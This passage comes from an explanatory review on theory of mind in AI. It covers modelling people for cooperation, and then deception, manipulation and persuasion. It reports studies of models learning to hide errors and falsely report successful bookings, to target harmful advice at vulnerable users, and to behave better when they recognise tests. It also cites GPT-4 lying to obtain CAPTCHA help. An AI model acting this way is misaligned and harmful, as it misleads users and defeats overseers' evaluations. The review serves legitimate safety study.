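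The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation network again scored significantly higher overall, though by less than in the simulations. It did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest the gap narrowed because people adapt. In one small kitchen, for example, they learned to stay out of the way of an agent that always took the same route to deliver soup.

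The agent trained with the imitation network was also better at adapting. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it kept to the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions. The other agents usually relied on everyone travelling in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

A separate experiment tested the effect of a wrong model. A planning program did well when it had an exact model of the stand-in. When it used the first network as its model but played with the second, it got stuck in loops, even though both networks imitated players from the same set of games. A model can therefore describe people well in general and still be too inaccurate for a planner that relies on it completely.

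The imitation network represented people's habits but not their goals or beliefs, so the experiment shows only that predicting people's behaviour helps. An agent may not even need a model of its particular partner. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent trained on many different ways of dividing the work played with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, and the teams scored higher on average than people did with an expert human partner. But adapting to different ways of dividing the work does not help if the agent is wrong about the goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who wants to make tomato soup. Her partner ignores this and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

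### Following vague instructions

People often leave out details that a listener can work out from the situation. Someone who sets out three plates and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" wants three of each. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a system called CLIPS that uses both words and actions to infer what a person wants. It assumes that she has made a plan for herself and her assistant, follows her part of it, and describes some of the important steps aloud. For each possible goal *g* and joint plan π, it calculates

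P(g, π | what she did and said) ∝ P(g, π) × P(her actions | π) × P(her words | π)

To infer a person's goal, the assistant uses a language model to estimate the probability of her words and inverse planning for the rest. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals she might have. If she asks it to unlock a red door and there are two, it may unlock the one that leads to both gems she might want.

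The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions. If CLIPS treated those actions as part of the person's plan, an assistant that had been standing still might infer that she had chosen a goal she needed no help with, and so keep standing still.

One set of tests used 30 problems in a game with keys, doors and four gems, where the person gives one instruction. One hundred people also judged some of these problems. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the right goal, and the share of the keys and doors it chose that were the right ones:

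| Method | Probability given to the right goal | Correct share of the help chosen |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% |
| People | 67% | 83% |
| Inverse planning from words only | 55% | 90% |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 31% | 43% |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 39% |
| Following the instruction literally | not measured | 65% |

No method could reach 100 per cent in the first column, because some problems contain too little information to identify the goal. The inverse-planning and literal methods took 26 to 68 per cent more steps than CLIPS to reach the goal. In 25 problems set in a simulated home, CLIPS gave the right goal a probability of 63 per cent, compared with 37 per cent from words alone.

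These results show that knowing what a person is doing can make her words much easier to interpret. They are less informative about how well CLIPS would work in a real home. The simulated person followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, and CLIPS considered every possible goal, which would be impractical if there were thousands. CLIPS also cannot ask questions, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest adding that ability. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models.

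### Remembering a developer's preferences

Software developers have preferences that they do not repeat in every request, such as which tools to use or how much code to change at once. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that keeps a model of the developer. The second agent stores past sessions, summarises what the developer wanted in each, and combines the summaries into a profile. The coding agent can consult the second agent during a task.

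The researchers tested this on 500 real software problems, replacing the original descriptions with vague requests. GPT-5 played the developers, using 15 profiles based on 453 sessions with real developers. When the coding agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 59.7 per cent of the problems with the second agent's help and 18.1 per cent without it. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4 and 13.5 per cent instead.) On another set of vague requests, which came with no record of earlier sessions, it scored 63.4 per cent with help and 51.9 per cent without.

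A coding agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved fewer of the problems when it searched old sessions itself (14.4 per cent) than when it had no access to them (18.7 per cent). Raw transcripts contain a lot of irrelevant text, whereas a profile states the user's preferences directly.

Knowing a developer's preferences may help an agent fix a bug by letting it choose its questions better. The simulated developers had the full description of the problem, but some would answer only one question and might refuse to answer if the agent asked too many. The test may exaggerate the benefit, because GPT-5 had rewritten the developers' messages in the old sessions to fit their profiles, which probably made their preferences easier to recognise.

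Seventeen professional developers then used the system for three weeks in their own work. They accepted 74.1 per cent of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12.1 per cent with modifications. Acceptance fell sharply when the system had very little information. The trial shows that developers found most of the suggestions reasonable, but without a control group it does not show that they worked faster or produced better code.

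### Would asking, or a larger model, do as well?

A machine needs some model of a person's goals even if it can ask her what she wants. In the suitcase example, asking makes sense because a question is much less trouble than a mistake. But the robot has to recognise that there are two possibilities before it can ask about them, and it has to estimate how likely each one is to decide whether the question is worthwhile. This model might not need to be a separate one if the machine runs on a language model capable enough to work out what she wants from the conversation.

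Repeated questions also become a burden. If the robot has learned her habits well enough to be right 95 per cent of the time, acting without asking is worth 9.1, slightly more than asking every time. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, every agent had instructions to ask when uncertain, yet the coding agent still did far better with the profile.

The evidence is better for relying on a more capable language model. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four techniques for improving theory of mind in language models. Two used prompts, such as telling the model to take the other person's perspective, and two used further training. The techniques raised scores on static tests, but none significantly improved how well the models helped simulated users answer questions, write code or edit documents. On questions about mathematics,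 physics and morality, GPT-4o was right 83.2 per cent of the time without the techniques and 82.6 to 83.4 per cent with them. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.4 per cent without them and 69.6 to 71.0 per cent with them. The choice of model therefore made far more difference than any of the techniques.

The techniques did help GPT-4o slightly in conversations about emotional support, where understanding the other person is a larger part of the task. But when 100 people ranked replies from different versions of the models during conversations about problems such as a crisis at work, the differences were often too subtle to notice. Training Llama also made its replies score worse on ethics.

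These results are consistent with the findings on coding agents. Gong and colleagues tried to improve a general skill, while the coding agent received information about a particular developer that no model could infer from the request alone. A more capable model would still need that information, but it might not need a second agent to organise it. When Zhou and colleagues had a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent do both jobs, it solved only 27 per cent of a sample of 100 problems. They attribute this to the difficulty of handling so much material at once, which newer models may manage better. A written profile would still have an advantage, because the developer could read and correct it.

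### People model the machine too

How well a person and a machine work together also depends on what the person understands about the machine. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) argues that people need a "Theory of AI's Mind", an understanding of its strengths, weaknesses and quirks. A user who knows that a chatbot cannot see her screen will describe the error message instead of just writing "it's broken".

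Researchers use the term "mutual theory of mind" when each side models the other. The agent in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) regularly writes down what it has inferred about its partner's habits and plans, and how it should adjust. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) instead helps the person predict the agent's moves, by adding arrows to the kitchen in the game Overcooked that show where the agent will probably go next.

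Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied what makes people good at working with AI. They analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a language model. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. People who were good at the problems on their own still did best with AI, but weaker solvers improved the most.

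Riedl and Weidmann found that people with stronger theory of mind did better when they worked with AI, but not when they worked alone, which suggests that theory of mind was not just a sign of general ability. The quality of the AI's responses also varied with how much a user took the AI's perspective from moment to moment. These are correlations, so another skill that matters only in conversation, such as writing clearly, might explain part of the result.

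Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report more details of the study. People improved even on problems that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers. For users whose theory of mind score was zero, the estimated benefit of working with AI was about zero, though with a wide margin of error. The results also fit a partnership in which only the person adapts. Riedl is an author of both papers, so the second is not independent confirmation.

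A larger model may not be enough to make a better helper. In the same study, GPT-4o raised people's performance by only six points more than Llama-3.1-8B did, although it is far more capable. In *ChatBench*, a study of 7,336 conversations between people and two language models, a model's accuracy on its own did not predict how accurate people were when they worked with it.

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) concludes that good collaboration requires people and machines to adapt to each other, but does not require the machine to have a theory of mind. It also says that pretending a machine has one could make collaboration worse, presumably because users would expect it to understand more than it does. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a theory of mind. A machine can adapt to a person only if it registers something about what she is doing or trying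 to do. If it uses that information to predict her next move, it already has a theory of mind by the prediction standard, though perhaps not by stricter ones.

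## When does a good model of people help a system mislead or manipulate them?

A good model of people helps a system mislead them when the system, or whoever controls it, gains from their believing something whether or not it is true. To deceive someone, a system has to predict what she will believe after she sees or hears something. Better predictions make deception more likely to succeed, but they don't give the system a reason to deceive. An assistant that notices a user has misread a contract can use that same inference to correct her or to take advantage of her.

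Deception here means causing false beliefs in order to achieve something. Manipulation means influencing someone by exploiting a weakness, such as loneliness or a wish for approval, instead of giving them good reasons. Persuasion doesn't have to involve either.

*LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment* (Street, 2024) describes both the opportunities and the risks of theory of mind in language models. A system that can infer what a user knows can explain things at the right level, but it can also predict which omissions she won't notice. If it can infer how she feels, it can comfort her or make her dependent on it. The paper's main example of deception is GPT-4, which got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) for it by falsely claiming to have a visual impairment, which gave the person an innocent explanation for an odd request.

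### Ability and motive

Research on children supports a link between theory of mind and lying, though it is unclear which part of theory of mind matters. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* defines lying as saying something one believes to be false so that someone else will believe it. It cites experiments in which children who lied better also did better on theory of mind stories. However, *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 children three times and found that understanding false beliefs did not predict how their lying developed. Understanding that people want different things did predict it, as did understanding who has had access to a piece of information.

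People can also use theory of mind to tell kind lies. *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that children's willingness to lie for someone else's benefit was related to their understanding of false beliefs. Street cites evidence that children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, but also that the ringleaders among bullies have better theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defend the victims.

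A simple calculation separates ability from motive. Suppose a system gains G if a person believes its lie and loses L if she sees through it. If *p* is the probability that she believes it, lying pays on average when

p × G > (1 - p) × L

If a successful lie gains the system 10 and a caught lie loses it 20, lying is better than honesty only when *p*, the probability that the lie is believed, is above two thirds. Suppose half of the system's users would believe the lie 90 per cent of the time, and the other half 40 per cent of the time. A system that cannot tell the two groups apart would succeed 65 per cent of the time if it lied to everyone, so it does better to be honest with everyone. A system that can tell them apart does best by lying only to the first group.

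Theory of mind affects *p*, but G has to come from somewhere else. If the system gets nothing out of the person being wrong, G is zero and lying is never worthwhile, however well the system can predict her. For CICERO, the gain came from a game that players can win by breaking promises. For an assistant, it might come from its training, from the person who deploys it, or from a test it has to pass.

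### Rewarding what looks good

Developers train many assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the system's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when the people comparing outputs see only part of what the system did.

In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and then a second program that needs it. The person judges the result from a log, but the assistant can keep error messages out of it. Suppose the driver is worth 1 point to her and the second program 10, while a failed attempt loses 5 points and hiding the failure loses 1 more. If the log doesn't mention the second program, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried to install it and that it hid a failure.

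| What happens to the second program | Real value of the whole job | What the log shows about it | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It installs | 11 | Success | 11 |
| It fails, and the assistant reports the error | -4 | An error | -4 |
| It fails, and the assistant hides the error | -5 | Nothing | -2 |
| The assistant does not try | 1 | Nothing | -2 |

Suppose the installation works half the time. An assistant that reports errors is worth 3.5 points on average, and she estimates this correctly. An assistant that hides errors is worth 3, but she estimates it at 4.5. Training on her judgement will therefore produce an assistant that hides errors. She would rate the honest assistant higher only if she were more than 83 per cent sure that silence meant a hidden error.

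Making her more suspicious can cause a different problem. If the installation works only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the driver. But a very suspicious person would take the silence as a sign of a hidden failure, so training would favour an attempt that usually fails but leaves a record. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, giving up real value to make a better impression. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

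They prove that one problem or the other must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not the one that is best, as long as the situation fully determines what the person sees. The reason is that, on average,

apparent value = real value + overestimate - underestimate

The policy that looks best to the person seems more valuable than the best policy but is actually less valuable. It must therefore either increase her overestimates, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or reduce her underestimates in a way that lowers the real value.

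Training can teach the assistant to hide errors even if it has no model of the person, because she gives higher ratings when errors are hidden. Natural selection can similarly make a harmless fly look like a wasp, although the fly knows nothing about birds. A model of what she can see would make the behaviour more flexible, because the assistant could then hide failures in situations that never came up in training.

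A model of the person can also help prevent the problem. A training procedure that accounts for what she sees and what she concludes from it can infer from her ratings what she really wants. In four small simulated tests, standard training never found the best policy, while the corrected procedure found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The correction requires knowing the person's beliefs in advance, which would be difficult for complex tasks.

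### Finding the users who can be misled

Training on approval can also teach a model whom to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. This small open model had already had safety training. In one setting, a user asks for a flight and the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the error and dislikes hearing about it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users tell a therapy chatbot that they want, for example, to take drugs or steal, and they give it good ratings for encouraging them.

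The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to give those users harmful advice and everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even without such hints. The model's written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

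Standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language did not detect the harmful behaviour. The model scored about the same on them after training with 2 per cent vulnerable users as it had before. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the behaviour. When another model filtered out harmful conversations in the flight setting, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather.

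Language models played the users and supplied their ratings, so the experiments show that this kind of targeting can develop, but not how often it would with real people. Google's Gemma 2 models also became more harmful when trained this way, so the problem is not unique to Llama. All these models date from 2024.

There is more evidence from real users about sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing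 to repair the relationship, but they trusted that model more. In Sofroniew and colleagues' 2026 experiments, steering Claude towards positive emotions also made it more sycophantic.

Sycophancy requires very little theory of mind, since users often reveal their opinions in their questions. A better model of the user might reduce sycophancy. Street describes a voter who wants to choose the best candidate for her community but prefers answers that do not challenge her political biases. An assistant that represents only her preference will flatter her. If it also represents her goal, it could challenge her biases, though it is unlikely to do so if its training rewards only her immediate reaction.

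### How much does persuasion depend on knowing the listener?

A common worry is that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to their personal data. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this with 900 people, who each debated a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Their opponent was either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows how the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side compared with the odds in debates between two people without such data:

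| Opponent | Change in odds | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with personal data | -15.7% | -42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | -16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data was clearly more persuasive than people. The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The odds were 48.7 per cent higher with the data, but the confidence interval runs from -2.9 to +127.6 per cent, so the difference could be due to chance.

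Other experiments have given conflicting results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages written by ChatGPT had more influence when they matched the reader's psychological profile. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a debating model given personal information changed opinions less than one given a simple prompt, although the margin of error was wide. The most persuasive version combined personalisation with fabricated statistics.

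A much larger study found only a small benefit from personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Personalisation, which used information such as a person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, added 0.43 points to the change in agreement on a 100-point scale. No method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, was less persuasive than the simple instruction.

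These results do not rule out a role for modelling the listener, because every model could read the person's replies and adapt to them. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. Some of that gain may have come from adapting to the person, though a conversation also has room for more arguments. The researchers also trained a network to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's opinion. Using it to choose among at least 12 replies made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. By the prediction standard, this network had a limited theory of mind. Adding personal data improved it very little, so it was mostly a model of listeners in general.

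*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In one experiment, the humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional canvasser.

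Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. After practising against the AI, the debaters still lost to it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, its lead disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the number of claims, the AI was no longer clearly more persuasive than people.

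If the AI had been winning because it understood its listeners better, it might have kept some of its lead with shorter messages, although shorter messages also leave less room to use that understanding. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. One explanation Hackenburg and colleagues consider is that making more claims increases the chance of including an argument the listener is receptive to. A persuader who doesn't know which argument will work can try many, so making more arguments may partly make up for a poor model of the listener.

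In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion, and participants largely could not tell them apart. In the 2025 study, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A system can therefore mislead many people while knowing very little about each of them, if they can't easily check what it says.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The experiments also involved strangers and low stakes. A fraud may depend on whom a particular victim trusts and what she already knows. Similarly, to give a character a false belief, the models that Slater and colleagues tested had to track what each character had seen. The small benefit of personal data in political conversations is weak evidence about such cases.

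### Recognising a test

A system might also model the people who evaluate it. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it for a real task. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental OpenAI training run.

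A model's ability to recognise tests matters if it behaves differently in them. Suppose a model would break a rule in 10 per cent of real tasks, but in only 1 per cent of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2 per cent of tests, evaluators will see it break the rule 9.8 per cent of the time, which is close to the real rate. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, they will see 8.1 per cent, and if it recognises 90 per cent, only 1.9 per cent. Its results improve as it recognises more tests, even though it becomes no safer. Because of this problem, Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their blackmail experiment.

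A model can recognise a test without deceiving anyone. A careful driver knows when an examiner is sitting beside her but drives the same way when alone. Recognising a test may not require much theory of mind either, since an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient email could reveal it. A model needs more theory of mind to work out what the evaluators hope to see and which failures they would notice.

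A model's written reasoning will not always show whether it has recognised a test. Recognition could affect its behaviour without appearing in the text, as with the well-known users in Zhong and colleagues' experiments.

### Honest uses and honest mistakes

Tact and teaching depend on the same predictions about people as deception does. Street points out that a good explanation leaves out what the listener already knows and matches her level of understanding. A teacher who knows that a pupil thinks heavy objects fall faster can choose an experiment that will change his mind. In Lang and colleagues' terms, a system informs people if it reduces their overestimates or underestimates, and misleads them if it increases either. An accurate model of what people believe could help a system inform or mislead them.

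A system can also mislead someone while saying only true things if it fails to predict what she will conclude. Suppose an assistant tells a user that her screening test for a rare disease is positive and that the test detects 90 per cent of cases. She may conclude that she almost certainly has the disease. But if one person in a hundred has it and the test also gives a positive result for 9 per cent of healthy people, her chance of having it is only about 9 per cent. Unless the assistant anticipates her mistake and explains this, it will frighten her, even though it has no motive to deceive her.

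Wrong inferences about a user's goals can cause harm too, especially when a system can act on its own. In one of Street's examples, a user who wants clearer instructions for a project complains about his boss, but the assistant thinks he wants to quit and sends a resignation letter. Accurate inferences can help prevent harm. If an assistant works out that someone asking how to combine certain chemicals intends to hurt people, it can refuse to answer.

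## Should AI systems be restricted in modelling people?

Some researchers have argued for building powerful AI systems with as little information about people as possible, while others think a system has to model people to find out what they want. Language models already learn a lot about people from human writing, so the practical question with these models is how to restrict what they and the companies that run them do with that information.

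### The case for avoiding human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out the argument for caution. Kumar then worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. They use "human models" to mean whatever a system learns about how people think or what they value. Even a program that only predicts whether people will approve of a plan counts as a human model.

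Kumar and Garrabrant first argue that human models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network, and inspectors who want a good network can only judge whether the design looks good. A system that knows only about transport cannot tailor its design to what the inspectors overlook, but one that also models them might produce a bad design that looks good, especially if that is easier than producing a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

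For example, suppose half of a system's designs are good, and the inspectors approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design then has an 82 per cent chance of being good. If the system learns what impresses the inspectors and gets 80 per cent of its bad designs past them, that chance falls to 53 per cent.

Avoiding human models would not remove the problem completely. If engineers keep adjusting a system until inspectors approve its design, they may select one that fools the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it operates less often than a system's own search for a design, but Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that learns to hide errors shows that it can still matter.

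The second argument is that programming mistakes are more dangerous in a system that understands people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a puzzle-solving system would fail at puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy people's preferences would work against those preferences. A faulty system with a good model of its overseers could also predict which loopholes they would miss. Someone could try to control a system whose goals include people's welfare by threatening to harm people. Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

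They want more research on systems without human models, alongside the usual approaches, but do not claim that these arguments are decisive. A related proposal would confine powerful systems to science and engineering tasks, such as proving theorems or designing new manufacturing methods.

### The case for modelling people

The opposing view is associated with Stuart Russell, who helped introduce assistance games. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that machines should aim to satisfy people's preferences, remain uncertain about them, and learn about them from people's behaviour. On this view, a machine is dangerous if it pursues a fixed goal without accounting for whether people might object. For example, a machine told only to shorten bus journeys might have buses skip half their stops unless it also modelled the passengers' wish to board there.

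Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this, including that it is hard to specify a task fully without referring to people and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. It is also unclear how a system that only proves theorems would help bring about the future that people want. Another objection is that if people monitor a system's reasoning, the system will probably learn about them to satisfy them, so a strict ban on human models could rule out this useful kind of oversight.

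The disagreement is partly about whether a system is more likely to misunderstand what people want or to learn to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should either build very good human models or avoid them entirely, so they recommend making this choice early in a system's design.

### What language models change

Developers of language models made this choice by training on human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant expected a system trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video.

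Limiting a language model to scientific work would not remove what it has learned about people. A model used only to prove theorems might still recognise the name of the mathematician checking its proofs. Zhong and colleagues found that recognising a user can slightly change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. Removing information about people from the training text would be difficult, because textbooks and code comments also reveal how people think. Avoiding models of people is more realistic for a specialised system, such as one trained only on protein structures.

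Language models do not fully fit Russell's approach either, because a model rewarded in training for a person's approval may use what it knows about her to please her rather than help her.

### Limiting or showing what a system infers

A developer could stop an assistant from storing personal details, or train it not to infer them. Privacy is a stronger reason for such limits than preventing manipulation, because the evidence that they would prevent it is weak. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) notes that studies of personalised persuasion have conflicting results, perhaps partly because they define personalisation differently. An assistant can also adapt to what someone writes during a conversation without storing any of it.

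The limits also have drawbacks. The coding agent that Zhou and colleagues tested solved far more problems when it had a profile of the developer. Hiding personal traits can also hide discrimination, because a company must know some users' ethnicity to find out whether its assistant gives one ethnic group worse advice. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, allows companies to process such sensitive data to detect and correct certain biases. They may do so only when other data would not work, and must delete the data no later than when they have corrected the bias.

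Another option is to show users what a system infers about them, as Chen and colleagues' dashboard does. Their trial does not show that seeing these estimates makes people harder to manipulate.

### Testing for manipulation before release

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably follow. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. If a model reaches that level, Google can release it only after an internal body decides the remaining risk is acceptable.

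The framework calls this level exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". It also lets Google consider whether another company's model is equally capable but has weaker safeguards, since releasing its own model would then add less risk. If every company reasoned this way, safeguards across the industry could fall to the level of the least careful company.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe how the company tests for manipulation. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India for studies about public policy, investments and food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had instructed to argue for one side without revealing this goal. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards that favoured one side. Participants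 could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or investing part of a bonus payment.

On policy and investments, the conversations changed people's beliefs more than the cards did. The results for supplements were weaker. Without an instruction to manipulate, the model was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view someone already held.

Another language model counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. They appeared in 30.3 per cent of Gemini's replies when it was told to use them and 8.8 per cent when it was not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people's views or actions on policy. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effects on people. The effects also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the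 US. A model that seems safe in an American test about investments might have a different effect on people in India or on decisions about health.

These tests measure all changes in belief and behaviour, including those caused by good arguments. The researchers had also given Gemini a hidden goal, so the 8.8 per cent figure does not show how often it manipulates ordinary users. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) notes that the tests simulate misuse and that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere. The tests are better evidence of what a model could do for a dishonest operator than of whether it would manipulate someone without instructions.

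### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

Another approach tries to make a model less deceptive by changing how it represents other people. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research on empathy. Unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap between their responses to their own pain and to other people's.

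The researchers' main test is a story in which the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object, but only the model knows which room it is in. When Bob asks, the model must recommend a room. The researchers adapted this test from work by Thilo Hagendorff. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), he found that GPT-4 consistently recommended sending a burglar to the wrong room, while an older version of GPT-3 could not carry out even simple deceptions.

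For training, Carauleanu and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. One asks which room the model would suggest to itself if it wanted to steal the object, and the other asks which room it would suggest to Bob if he wanted to steal it. Training adjusts the model to minimise

L = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ - oᵢ)²

where *s* and *o* are the activations at one layer for the prompts about itself and about Bob, and *n* is how many activations there are. The model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it processes the question about Bob in the same way, it should tell him the truth too.

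The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training. The treasure hunt and escape room are new stories that the researchers did not use in training:

| Model | Burglar | Treasure hunt | Escape room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 99.7 | 98.8 → 59.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 0 | 98.8 → 6.6 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 → 2.7 | 99.6 → 0 | 100 → 0.5 |

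By comparison, asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. On a general test of ability, the two larger models lost less than half a point out of 10, and Mistral's score hardly changed.

The training could cause a different problem if it worked too well. A tutor trained this way might assume that a student shares its beliefs, and fail to notice what the student has misunderstood. Carauleanu and colleagues checked for this with a story in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places. The two smaller models always correctly identified where Bob thought the object was, and the largest did so 95.2 per cent of the time. These results are reassuring, but the test used only one simple story.

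The models may also have learned something narrower than honesty. In the burglar story, a model that always names the room with the expensive object gets a perfect score. A story in which Bob asks for the cheap object would test for this, since an honest model should then name the other room. Mistral's failure on the treasure hunt shows that the training does not always carry over to new situations. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers acknowledge that their scenarios were simple. They suggest testing the method on models that conceal their aims over long periods, which would be closer to the deception that most worries safety researchers.

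### What the law restricts

The EU's AI Act restricts some ways AI systems can use models of people but does not ban the models themselves. Its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. One covers systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

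Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation more broadly, and count an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as harmful even if it fails. Suppose a chatbot makes a lonely user feel guilty so that she keeps talking for another ten minutes. This would be manipulation by their definition, but would probably not cause enough harm to break the law.

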